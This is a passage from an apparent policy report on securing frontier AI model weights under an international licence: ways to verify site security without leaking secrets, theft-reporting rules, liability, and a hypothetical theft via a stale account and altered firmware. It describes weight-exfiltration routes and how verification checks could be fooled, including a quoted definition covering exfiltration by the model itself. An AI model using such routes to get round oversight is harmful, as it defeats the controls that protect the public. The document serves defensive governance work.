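| Details of unrepaired flaws | The testers who found them, whoever must repair them, and one specialist from the body | Each is a ready-made route |
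| Alarm thresholds, decoy files, current guard schedule | The applicant and host | They lose most of their value once known |
| Names of people with access | The applicant, host and vetting agencies | Each name is a target |
| Encryption keys | The applicant | They unlock the weights |

Entries that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. An intelligence agency that knew the chip model, the month of the last firmware update and the name of a maintenance contractor could work out which flaw to exploit and whose laptop to use to get the exploit inside. Somebody at the licensing body should read the whole shareable part for combinations that would help a thief before it goes to members.

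Other entries become safer to share with time, although a floor plan stays sensitive for as long as the building stands. Last spring's guard schedule is of little use to a thief once the host has changed its patrols, so the reviewer could see it a few months late and still learn whether guards had really been on duty.

An applicant with poor alarms has the same excuse for withholding its thresholds as one with good alarms. The body therefore needs some way to check the restricted parts without circulating them. These are the main candidates:

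| Approach | What other states learn | Whom they must trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification by the home state | That a government vouches for the site | That government's regulator | The regulator favours its own country's company |
| Panel that reports only pass or fail | One answer per claim | Every member of the panel | A member briefs their own government |
| Reading room with split access | One part of the file each | The applicant, to supply the whole file | Nobody notices an attack that combines two parts |
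| Sealed commitment | Nothing until the applicant opens it | The applicant, to have sealed a true file | The file was false, or nobody detects the theft |
| Hardware attestation | Which code the chips have loaded | The chip's manufacturer | Somebody extracts a key or built in a backdoor |
| Secure weight module | The design of a device, but not the weights in it | The factory and whoever holds the keys | Nobody has built one, and customers could still distil the model |

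### Letting home governments certify

Trager and colleagues would keep foreign reviewers out of the developer's files. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's own regulator would apply the agreed standards to local developers, and the organisation would check that the regulator did its job. They argue that this would make states with frontier developers less afraid of losing technology. They base the proposal on how international bodies oversee civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering.

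Trade would give countries an incentive to comply. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate, so states that wanted to stop enforcing them would have to act together. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies directly.

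Under this scheme, other states learn very little about any one site. This helps keep its defences secret, but it also makes it harder for those states to notice if a regulator is lenient, as it may be with a world-leading company that employs thousands of people. The licensing body could look at the regulator's powers, staff and past decisions. If about one application in four deserved refusal, an honest regulator would have only a 3% chance of approving 12 in a row, so such a run would be suspicious. But a regulator could learn to avoid suspicion by refusing a few minor applicants.

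The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on someone else's checks. Most countries relied heavily on American certification of the aircraft, and the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people before authorities grounded it. Those crashes were public, but a theft of model weights can leave no trace, so a regulator that approved weak protection might never be found out.

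Rival states would also need some way to check each other's regulators. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assumes that domestic enforcement works and doesn't cover how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop a scheme before technical limits do.

Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as intelligence. A project that relied on a government to reach SL5 could fall under that exclusion. The government would then have an easy way to remove its most dangerous project from international oversight.

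### The ceiling in Common Criteria

Governments already accept one another's security evaluations of ordinary IT products. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, a licensed laboratory tests a product such as a firewall, a national authority certifies the result, and the other members of a recognition arrangement accept the certificate. The arrangement has more than 30 members, including the United States but not China or Russia.

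The standard has seven *evaluation assurance levels*, EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require the laboratory to see more of the design and to consider stronger attackers. Members used to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4. A revision in 2014 lowered the general limit to EAL2, though members also recognise checks on how the maker repairs flaws. They recognise certificates above that limit, up to EAL4, only if the certificates follow a detailed specification that members have written together for that type of product. A smaller European group recognised certificates up to EAL4 in general, and higher levels for smart cards and a few similar devices.

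An EAL2 evaluation assumes an attacker with basic abilities and doesn't require the laboratory to read the source code, while an EAL4 evaluation requires it to see some of the code. Automatic recognition among these mostly friendly governments therefore generally stops well below the level of attacker that matters for SL4. Members chose the lower limit partly for secrecy and partly because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. Reproducibility would be a problem for a licensing body too, because it would need comparable judgements about whole sites, which are far more complicated than firewalls and never quite alike.

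The exception for shared specifications is worth copying. Member states could agree in detail how to test an outbound limit or a two-person approval system. They could then accept one another's results for that item without claiming to agree about the whole site.

### Panels and reading rooms

If members won't rely on the home government, they could appoint a panel that both the applicant's government and its rivals accept. The panel would see the restricted file and report only whether each claim passed. Gekker and colleagues mention cleared assessors, tiered disclosure and strict data handling as ways to protect proprietary information, but insist that protecting it shouldn't limit an assessment's scope, especially for high-risk systems. The agenda discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. They have a commercial interest in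 more assessment, but the safeguards would be sensible whoever did the work.

If approval required all five members to agree, any one of them could block a rival's training run. If three votes were enough, two dishonest members would need to mislead only one honest colleague to approve a weak application. If four votes were required, one dishonest member could neither block a strong application nor push through a weak one unless others made mistakes.

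A voting rule can't prevent a member from leaking the file. If each of the five had a 5% chance of passing it to an intelligence agency, the chance of at least one leak would be 23%. Choosing experts from neutral countries might help, but an expert from a small neutral state has probably never seen a top-priority operation from the inside. Ties to a neutral country can also hide foreign control. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries.

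Even a one-word answer reveals information about the defences. If panel members could ask unlimited yes-or-no questions, they would need only ten to find an alarm threshold anywhere between 1 and 1,000 gigabytes to the nearest gigabyte. The panel should therefore settle its questions before it opens the file. The body should also delay publishing a "fail" until the applicant has made repairs, because publishing it earlier would alert intelligence agencies to an applicant with weak defences. The delay would harm nobody else, since the applicant would not start training in the meantime.

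A reading room limits what panel members can take away. They read the file at the applicant's site, on the applicant's screens, and leave their notes behind, though they can still remember a gap in a wall. The applicant could also split the file, so that one specialist reads about the building, another about the network and a third about suppliers. No single reader could then plan a complete attack, but two allied governments could compare what their experts remembered.

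Splitting the file also weakens the review, since real attacks cross the boundaries between specialisms. The building specialist may know that a technician's pass opens a certain cupboard, and the network specialist may know that the cupboard contains an unencrypted switch, but neither would see the danger. They could meet and ask each other narrow questions ("can a technician get to switch 14 alone?") without sharing their drawings. This takes longer than reading one file, and it works only if somebody thinks of the right question.

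### Sealed commitments

A *cryptographic commitment* can hold an applicant to its file without anyone else reading it. The applicant adds a long random number to the file, computes a fingerprint of the two together, and gives the licensing body only the 32-byte fingerprint. If the body later needs the file, the applicant hands over the file and the random number, and the body computes the fingerprint again. A match shows that the file has not changed.

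The random number prevents a member state from working out the guard schedule by trial and error. If there were only 5,000 plausible schedules, the state could compute the fingerprint of each one and see which matched. With a long random number added, it would have to guess that number too.

A commitment can also cover a growing log. The applicant's computers could combine the fingerprints of about a million entries in pairs, then keep pairing the results until a single fingerprint remained. To prove that one entry had been in the log, the applicant would reveal that entry and 20 fingerprints, which total 640 bytes. The other entries would stay secret. If the applicant sent the final fingerprint to the body every night, it couldn't rewrite an awkward access record the following week.

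A sealed file does not show that the defence is good. The applicant could seal a false statement, and the body would discover this only by opening the file and comparing it with other evidence. If a theft goes undetected, nobody may ever ask to open the file. The body could reduce this problem by opening a few entries at random each quarter, starting with ones that are no longer sensitive, such as old guard schedules. The licence should also require the body to assume that a lost or unreadable file contained whatever would be worst for the applicant, because an applicant with something to hide would otherwise have a reason to lose it.

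### Letting machines answer

Hardware attestation lets a chip report which code it has loaded without revealing the weights, so in principle the body could check part of the defence remotely. A rival state would have to trust the company that made the chip and put the key inside it, and that company answers to its own government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that using attestation between rivals would require several countries to audit the hardware and software together for backdoors. It also thinks confidential computing is unlikely to keep data secret from all state-level attackers.

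The applicant could use the same technology to answer questions about its private records. Lawfare describes how one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the result, while the other confirms that the correct code ran on the correct data without seeing it. The applicant and its rivals might write a short program that reads the access-control settings and reports only whether more than 20 people can open the weights. Everyone could read the program, but only the applicant would see the names of the people with access.

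The program could confirm the settings it receives, but it could not rule out a second set of administrator accounts elsewhere on the host's systems. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, such methods already work at a limited scale for low-sensitivity computations. For extremely sensitive ones, data centres would first need serious investment in security. The rivals would therefore need one computer that was secure enough for both of them before they could check whether another was secure. They could build a neutral data centre together, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests, though Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

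Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical piece of hardware, a *secure weight module* that would store the weights and do every calculation with them inside one tamper-resistant device. Even the best current confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and accept only a few fixed commands. Staff could write weights into its memory once, and no pathway would carry them back out. A separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything unexpected.

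If even someone standing next to the module couldn't get the weights out, a reviewer would have less need to know most secrets about the building and its staff. Members could study the module's published design, pick samples from the factory and take them apart, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. Gekker and colleagues say that such modules could support international verification, but that somebody must create, hold and replace the encryption keys. In current systems the hardware vendor usually does this, which rival states would be unlikely to accept.

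The complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and existing tamper-resistant devices contain far simpler chips. The experts behind the agenda ranked the module eighth in importance but didn't place it among their ten most cost-effective priorities. The module also wouldn't stop distillation.

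A more basic limitation for a training licence is that the module cannot hold the weights during training. It is for inference, and its memory accepts weights only once, whereas training changes every weight repeatedly. If modules existed by the end of the run, the applicant could move its finished model into them.

### Proving that a warhead is real

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. Before a country dismantles warheads under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the warheads are genuine, but the country can't let inspectors learn the design. The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, a machine that measures the warhead and displays only "valid" or "invalid". Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspector might steal the measurements, and the warhead's owner might rig the machine to approve a dummy.

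*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that never produces the sensitive measurement. It resembles a game with marbles. Alice has two cups that each hold 37 marbles, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. Out of his sight, she puts 63 marbles in each of two bags. Bob chooses at random which bag to empty into which cup, then counts the marbles in each cup. Both cups now hold 100, as he could have predicted, so he learns only that they started with equal numbers. If the numbers had differed, Alice could have filled the bags to hide it, but Bob would have had an even chance of emptying them into the wrong cups and exposing the difference.

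In the real version, the marbles are bubbles that neutrons create in small detectors. The owner secretly loads each set of detectors with the "negative" of a warhead's neutron image. The inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind a reference warhead and which goes behind the one under test. Neutrons then pass through both warheads. If the warheads are identical, the image and its negative add up to the same count everywhere, and the inspector sees a flat pattern with some random noise. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

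*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the idea on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors with an expected total of about 1,200 bubbles in each. An identical pattern produced the flat result, and the method could pick out patterns that differed significantly. The paper also calculates that, if a wrongly matched fake had a 10% chance of passing, an owner who presented fakes among ten items would escape detection 19% of the time in one round. More rounds would lower that figure. An owner who cheats also risks revealing secrets, because the negative no longer cancels the image.

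This is impressive, but it answers a narrower question than the reviewer's. The inspector needs to know whether one object is the same as another, while the reviewer needs to know whether a site would withstand attack. That depends on every route a thief might try, including ones that nobody on the reviewer's side has thought of. Showing that two data centres are identical would not establish that either is secure, because both could have the same fatal flaw.

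There is also no reference data centre to compare with. Even for warheads, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats how to establish a genuine reference as an open question. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting inspectors pick a warhead from an active missile or other delivery system, where a country is unlikely to keep dummies. That approach wouldn't work for data centres, because no finished one is known to be secure against the strongest states.

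Matching would still help with smaller claims. Suppose the host builds one reference server, and every member state takes an identical one apart. Inspectors could then check that the 2,500 servers in the enclave match it, without collecting details of each. But a state that found a flaw in the reference server could keep quiet about it, and would then have a way into all 2,500.

### What American and Chinese researchers think is possible

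In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November (Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Some in the industry want to go further. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

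In November Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, set out three complementary ways for the two countries to check claims about frontier AI, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Panels and site visits seem to belong to the first, cryptographic methods to the second, and special hardware or jointly built data centres to the third. The group expects verification to make more cooperation possible, but the mechanisms it describes vary in maturity, and it says that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and talks with governments and industry.

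That position is cautious and concerns claims about AI in general. A country might let a rival verify its chip count long before letting the rival judge how well it guards its best model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues more confidently that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement, though some kinds would need major investment first.

The two sides could start by developing the tools together, which Shih and colleagues also discuss. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a Cold War precedent. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, to try out methods for checking a limit on the size of tests. American and Chinese engineers could similarly attack a mock data centre that held random numbers in place of model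 weights and used neither country's real defences. They would learn whether their meters and checking programs worked, but each side would see some of the other's attack methods and would probably hold back its best ones.

### A divided file for the applicant

Suppose one member state of the licensing body is a rival of both the applicant's government and the host's, and its intelligence service is capable of OC5 operations. Like every other member, it would get the shareable part of the file, including the claimed security level and the attack test results for weaknesses that have been repaired.

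The applicant's government and the host's government would each send specialists to read the restricted part, and both would have to sign every finding. Each has some reason to watch the other, because the applicant's government doesn't want the host's agencies to take the model and the host's government doesn't want foreign spies in a local data centre. They might still agree to overlook a weakness that only their common rival could use, but neither would gain much by leaving it open.

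A panel of five would then vote on perhaps a dozen claims fixed in advance, each needing four votes to pass. The rival could nominate one member, who would see material about the building in a reading room but nothing about the network or the staff. The applicant would send the body a new fingerprint of its access logs every night.

For SL3, this should be enough. Independent testers can come close to an OC3 operation, so the rival wouldn't have to take anyone's word for the most important results. For SL4, the finding would depend heavily on specialists from two governments that the rival distrusts, and the reviewer should record this. The rival might accept this if its own companies' applications got the same treatment, because any state that abused a review could then expect the same in return. There is no comparable bargain for SL5, because only the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop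 could test the claim, and each of them would have to let the others try.

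## Reporting a theft and deciding what happens to the licence

Even a careful review may approve a site that a thief later breaks into. The licensing body must then decide what happens to the licence, usually before anyone knows what the thief took. Nobody can take back copied weights, so the licensing body can only limit further losses.

Discovery may also come late. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid code in an update to network software from the American company SolarWinds. Customers started installing the update in March, but the intrusion became public only in December. The hypothetical applicant's run lasts four months. At 1 megabyte per second, about 10 terabytes could leave the enclave in that time, enough for compressed copies of all 40 checkpoints.

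The first evidence of a theft is usually ambiguous. Suppose an alarm goes off in 90% of the weeks in which a thief is copying the weights and in 2% of other weeks, or about one false alarm a year. If a thief is copying them in one week out of a thousand, the chance of theft after an alarm is only about 4%. Halting a training run for weeks after every alarm would be excessive, but a 4% chance of theft justifies a phone call.

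### What should trigger a report

If the licence required reports only of confirmed thefts, the applicant could wait for proof that might never come. It should have to report three kinds of event:

| Event | Definition | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft | Someone without permission has obtained any part of the weights | A block of a checkpoint turns up on an outside server | 1 hour |
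| Suspected theft | Staff know facts that make theft a real possibility | The enclave sends data to an unknown address | 4 hours |
| Failure of a key control | A control named in the licence stopped working, whether or not anyone took advantage | A removed disk is missing, or the access log has a gap | 24 hours |

The definition of theft includes "any part" of the file because a thief can take it in pieces. Reports of failed controls are probably the most useful, because they don't depend on anybody noticing the thief. The licence should name perhaps ten key controls whose failure must be reported. If it required a report for every late signature in a building with 2,500 servers, the body would receive so many that it would soon stop reading them.

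### What AI laws require

California's SB 53 is much narrower. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied the applicant's whole model but nobody had been hurt yet, that clause would not require a report. By the time somebody was hurt, the developer might not be able to tell that the thief had used its model.

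A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same injury condition. It gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Counting from reasonable belief is better than counting from discovery, because a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

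An earlier version of the New York law would have covered more thefts. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to the weights as a safety incident. That version required an incident to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, but did not require an injury. A licence should follow the earlier version because the theft of a dangerous model increases the risk immediately.

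The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to what a licence needs. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights, even if no one was injured. It defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. Signatories must also report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

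The AI Act, on which the Code is based, is less clear about theft. The Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). A developer that hadn't signed the Code could argue that a theft with no visible harm isn't a serious incident.

### How nuclear operators report theft

American nuclear operators have much less time. eCFR's *Notification of physical security events*, the current text of the US rule, sets four deadlines according to how serious the event is:

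- 15 minutes after the operator starts its security response to an actual or imminent attack
- one hour if there is "reason to believe" that someone has stolen nuclear material, tried to, or threatened to
- four hours for an intruder in a protected area, or a newly discovered vulnerability that could defeat the plant's protective strategy
- eight hours for a security failure that could let someone in undetected, if the operator has not put a substitute measure in place in time

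Until 2023, operators had one hour to report any kind of event. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced that limit to take account of each event's importance and give operators more flexibility, according to the Federal Register (2023). An operator can retract a report that proves mistaken, which makes reporting early less risky. For most events, the operator must also send a written account within 60 days, according to the NRC.

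A licensing body should copy both the graded deadlines and the right to retract. It can't copy the stocktaking behind the nuclear rules, because that relies on an operator measuring how much uranium is missing, and a thief can copy model weights without removing the originals.

Countries also tell one another about missing material through the Incident and Trafficking Database, which the IAEA set up in 1995. Sharing is voluntary, as the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) explain. By the end of 2025 the database held 4,626 incidents, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026). In most cases, nobody recovered the stolen material.

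Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported an incident in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The number of reported incidents still rose from 147 to 236, which the IAEA attributes to states reporting older incidents. The figures therefore depend on when governments choose to report as well as when material goes missing.

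The database has a separate group for incidents where the evidence doesn't show whether anyone intended trafficking or malicious use. These make up 24% of cases, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). A register of weight thefts would need the same category, because without it officials would have to call every unexplained event either a theft or a false alarm.

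### Who learns about it

The last column of this table shows how much data could leave the applicant's enclave at 1 megabyte per second before each deadline. A full copy of the applicant's model would take up 200 gigabytes after tenfold compression.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Who else may see it | Data that could leave first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | 1,296 GB |
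| EU Code, 5 days | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Limited by the AI Act's confidentiality rules | 432 GB |
| New York, 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | 259 GB |
| US nuclear rule, 1 hour | The regulator's operations centre | Classified details normally go over secure lines | 3.6 GB |

Under all three AI rules, a thief could finish copying the model before the report was due. A sensible company would cut the connection long before then, but the authorities can't warn other developers until they learn of the attack.

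California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymous, combined information each year. If a licensing scheme covered perhaps ten developers, readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described.

A licensing body would need to release the news in stages. It should first tell other licensees that share the victim's host, chips or software what signs of intrusion to look for. It could tell member states that a theft had occurred once the victim had closed the route the thieves used. If a member state were a suspect, its officials should see nothing from the investigation. The public should hear sooner if the stolen model could put people in immediate danger.

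### The US–China channel

The United States and China announced on 26 September 2026, after a summit, that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel might be a place to raise a theft, but China's one-page statement gave few details. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a system for notifying each other of incidents with possible national security implications. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported that it was unclear which agencies would run it or what would trigger an alert.

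The channel is a poor place for one country to accuse the other of theft. The accused government would almost certainly deny it, as China denied the distillation accusations that same month. The message would also tell the thief's intelligence agency that its intrusion had been discovered, so investigators would lose the chance to watch it. Accusations of spying can go through ordinary diplomacy, where a government can attach sanctions or expulsions to them.

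A warning that named no suspect would be more useful. If a criminal group stole a model that could help make biological weapons, both countries would be in danger. A stolen model might also carry out a cyberattack that looked like the work of the developer's government. If that government had already told the other country that copies were outside its control, the warning could prevent a mistaken retaliation.

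Such mistakes are plausible. TechSpot reports that in spring 2026 the United States nearly intercepted a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false claim. Even so, a government would be reluctant to admit to its main rival that it had lost a model, and would probably wait until it had closed the route.

### From repairs to a ban

The licensing body could respond in five ways, from mildest to most severe:

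| Consequence | When to use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | A key control failed, with no sign of theft | Repairs by fixed dates while training continues |
| Halt to training | Theft is suspected, or a failed control still exposes the weights | No new checkpoints, and existing ones go offline |
| Suspension | Theft is confirmed, or its cause is still unknown when the halt ends | No training until the body approves the site again |
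| Revocation | The licensee ignored a known weakness or lied to the body | The run ends for good |
| Bar on new applications | The licensee hid a theft, or broke the rules repeatedly | No new runs for several years |

A halt is meant to protect the weights, not to punish anyone, so the body shouldn't have to prove fault before ordering one. But if the applicant pays $2 an hour for each of its 20,000 chips, an idle day costs about $960,000. A rival could also deliberately cause a halt by breaking in just far enough to set off an alarm. The first halt should therefore last no more than 72 hours unless the body finds a reason to extend it.

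### Fault or strict liability

*Strict liability* makes a licensee legally responsible for a theft however careful it was, while a *fault* rule makes it responsible only if it failed to do something it should have done.

Under strict liability, the body doesn't have to prove negligence when the thief has deleted the logs and the company holds the rest of the evidence. Strict liability also gives a company reason to find precautions that no rule requires, or to reconsider training a model that many states would want to steal. International conventions on nuclear accidents generally make the plant's operator liable regardless of fault, and victims needn't work out whether the operator or a supplier caused the accident. In return, the conventions let countries cap the amount the operator owes. They also require operators to have insurance or other funds to pay it.

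Strict liability for theft has a serious drawback because it penalises companies that detect intrusions. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year and would face a $1 billion penalty for any theft that came to light. If it would notice 30% of thefts, its expected penalty is $30 million a year. If better alarms raised that share to 90%, its expected penalty would rise to $90 million, an increase of $60 million a year on top of the cost of the alarms.

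Strict liability could also punish a company for a theft by an attacker that its licence did not require it to stop. If the body approved a site at SL4, it accepted that an OC5 operation might succeed. The harm may also exceed the value of everything the company owns, and raising the penalty above that value would have no further effect on the company's decisions.

Fault rules are fairer but encourage arguments about who was responsible. New York's law expressly leaves a large developer free to assert that another party caused the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as a way for a company that reports an incident to separate what it controlled from what third parties controlled. The applicant and its host could each use the same defence to blame the other.

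The best approach combines no-fault and fault-based consequences. After a theft, a licensee would have to accept a halt, make repairs and pay for the investigation whether or not it was at fault. Fines, revocation and bans would require fault, and missing records would count against whichever company had to keep them. The penalty for theft doesn't have to be the only incentive to invest in security, because the licence already requires that investment before training starts.

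### Making reports worth the cost

Severe penalties give companies a reason to hide a theft. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its reward programme for security researchers and had them sign confidentiality agreements, while an American regulator was investigating an earlier breach. The company disclosed the theft a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstruction.

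Suppose losing its licence would cost the applicant $5 billion, and it thinks a hidden theft has a 20% chance of being discovered. If the body revokes the licence after every theft, reporting costs $5 billion for certain, while hiding the theft costs $1 billion on average. The body would need to add a $20 billion fine for concealment to make hiding as expensive as reporting, and the applicant probably couldn't pay it. But if a prompt report led only to a halt and repairs costing $300 million, reporting would be cheaper than hiding the theft even without a fine.

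Existing penalties are far too small to have this effect. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, which is about what the applicant would pay for one day's use of its chips. A company that avoided a week's halt by staying silent would save more than the maximum fine. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state's penalty for failing to report applies to developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

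Leniency needs limits, or a company could neglect its security and then escape punishment by reporting the resulting theft. It should cover only prompt and complete reports of failures that were not deliberate, and should not cover a second theft by the same route. American pilots have had a comparable arrangement since 1976. Those who report their own accidental violations within ten days to a programme run by NASA, which isn't their regulator, usually avoid a fine or suspension.

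Competition authorities often let the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess escape its fine. If the applicant and the host both knew about a theft, the body could also treat whichever reported it first more leniently, so that neither could rely on the other's silence.

The EU Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm network act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* whether this principle will hold in practice. A licence would be more convincing if it barred the body from using the report itself as evidence of fault but let it use the underlying logs.

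Whistleblowers raise the chance that a hidden theft will come out. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 20% to 60% would triple the average cost of hiding a theft to $3 billion. SB 53 protects staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

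The law's main protections leave out people a licensing body would want to hear from, such as a developer's accountant who notices an odd payment to a hacker or a host's technician who notices a missing disk. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers at the AI Office. The licensing body should run one too, open to anyone who works for an applicant, host or contractor.

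### What a theft does to the case for approval

The body approved the run partly because it judged that the site would prevent theft of the weights. A defence that is "likely" to stop an attacker will sometimes fail, so one theft doesn't prove that judgement wrong. But the intrusion voids the auditor's attestation, so the applicant has to show again that the site meets its security level. The thief also now has a copy of the model that the conditions on use don't cover.

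Other licensees' runs may also need review. Suppose the thief used a flaw in management software that five other licensees run. If each has an independent 20% chance of having already lost its weights the same way, the chance that at least one has is 67%, and the body should ask all five to check within a day. The check is less urgent if the thief bribed one engineer. In either case, the body should revisit its assumptions about attackers, who may now have the stolen model's help.

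Whether halting the applicant's training run helps depends on what the thief already has. Suppose a thief steals a checkpoint halfway through the run. Halting the run prevents the theft of later, more capable versions by the same route. But a thief who also has the code, the data and the rest of the saved training state could still finish the training. If the remaining work would take two months on 20,000 chips, it would take the thief eight months on 5,000 equally fast chips.

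If the thief has the finished model, making the applicant withdraw its own copy could make matters worse. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them, and withdrawing it would leave only the thief with that ability. The body should therefore stop the applicant from serving the model only if serving it exposes the weights further or is dangerous in itself. It should be stricter about training, because continuing to train in a compromised building may let the thief steal a better model.

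A permanent stop after a theft would punish the applicant's customers as well as the applicant, and would give a rival state one more reason to steal. Some members will argue that letting the victim continue rewards carelessness, but that is a reason to punish fault rather than to impose a permanent stop.

### A theft from the hypothetical applicant

Suppose the applicant starts training on 1 September 2027. By mid-November it has finished 76 of the 120 days and saved about 25 checkpoints.

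| Date | What happens | What the licensing body does |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 02:10 | An alarm shows the server that writes checkpoints sending data to an unknown address; staff disconnect it half an hour later | Nothing yet |
| 16 November, 04:00 | The applicant reports a suspected theft and pauses the run | Confirms a 72-hour halt and orders both companies to preserve their logs |
| 17 November | Meter records show that 62 gigabytes left in 19 hours | Warns other licensees that use the host |
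| 19 November | Investigators find that the applicant's copy of the log of host administrators has a four-day gap in October | Extends the halt to 30 days |
| 24 November | The host denies responsibility | Gives both companies a week to produce their records |
| 1 December | Investigators establish how the intruder got in | Suspends the licence and tells member states, without naming a suspect |
| 16 December | Both companies have given their accounts | Decides |

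The 62 gigabytes are less than a third of a compressed copy, and a fragment that small might be useless on its own. But up to 346 gigabytes could have left during the four days missing from the log, and a meter reading can't show whether that traffic was legitimate. The body can't establish whether the thief has a complete model, so it should plan as though the thief does, but it should not treat that assumption as proof when it sets a penalty.

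Investigators find that the intruder used the account of a host technician who left in September. The intruder used it to access the checkpoint server and install altered firmware. The server then failed its hardware attestation, and one of the applicant's engineers, in a hurry to restart the run, added the new fingerprint to the approved list without testing the firmware.

The host argues that the theft would have failed if the engineer had tested the firmware, and the applicant replies that it would have failed if the host had closed the account. Both are right. The matrix of duties assigned closing the account to the host and testing the firmware to the applicant, so each is at fault for its own failure. The host had also stopped sending the applicant a live copy of the administrators' log for those four days, and nobody at the applicant noticed.

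The body fines the applicant for approving untested firmware but doesn't revoke the licence, because the applicant reported the suspected theft within two hours. The host pays a larger fine for leaving the account open and interrupting the log. If the host's government won't collect the fine, the body can refuse to approve new runs at the host's sites until the host pays. The host must also check every administrator account in the building before any licensee there resumes training.

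The applicant can restart once it has rebuilt the affected servers, an auditor has issued a new attestation, and testers have repeated their 30 attempts to send a dummy file out of the enclave and failed every time. If that takes until 17 January 2028, the run will finish on 1 March, and the idle chips will have cost about $60 million. During those two months, the body should also decide whether the intruder's methods look like a state's. If they do, the applicant's defences have failed against the kind of attacker it promised to stop when it claimed SL4, and repairing only the two known faults won't be enough.
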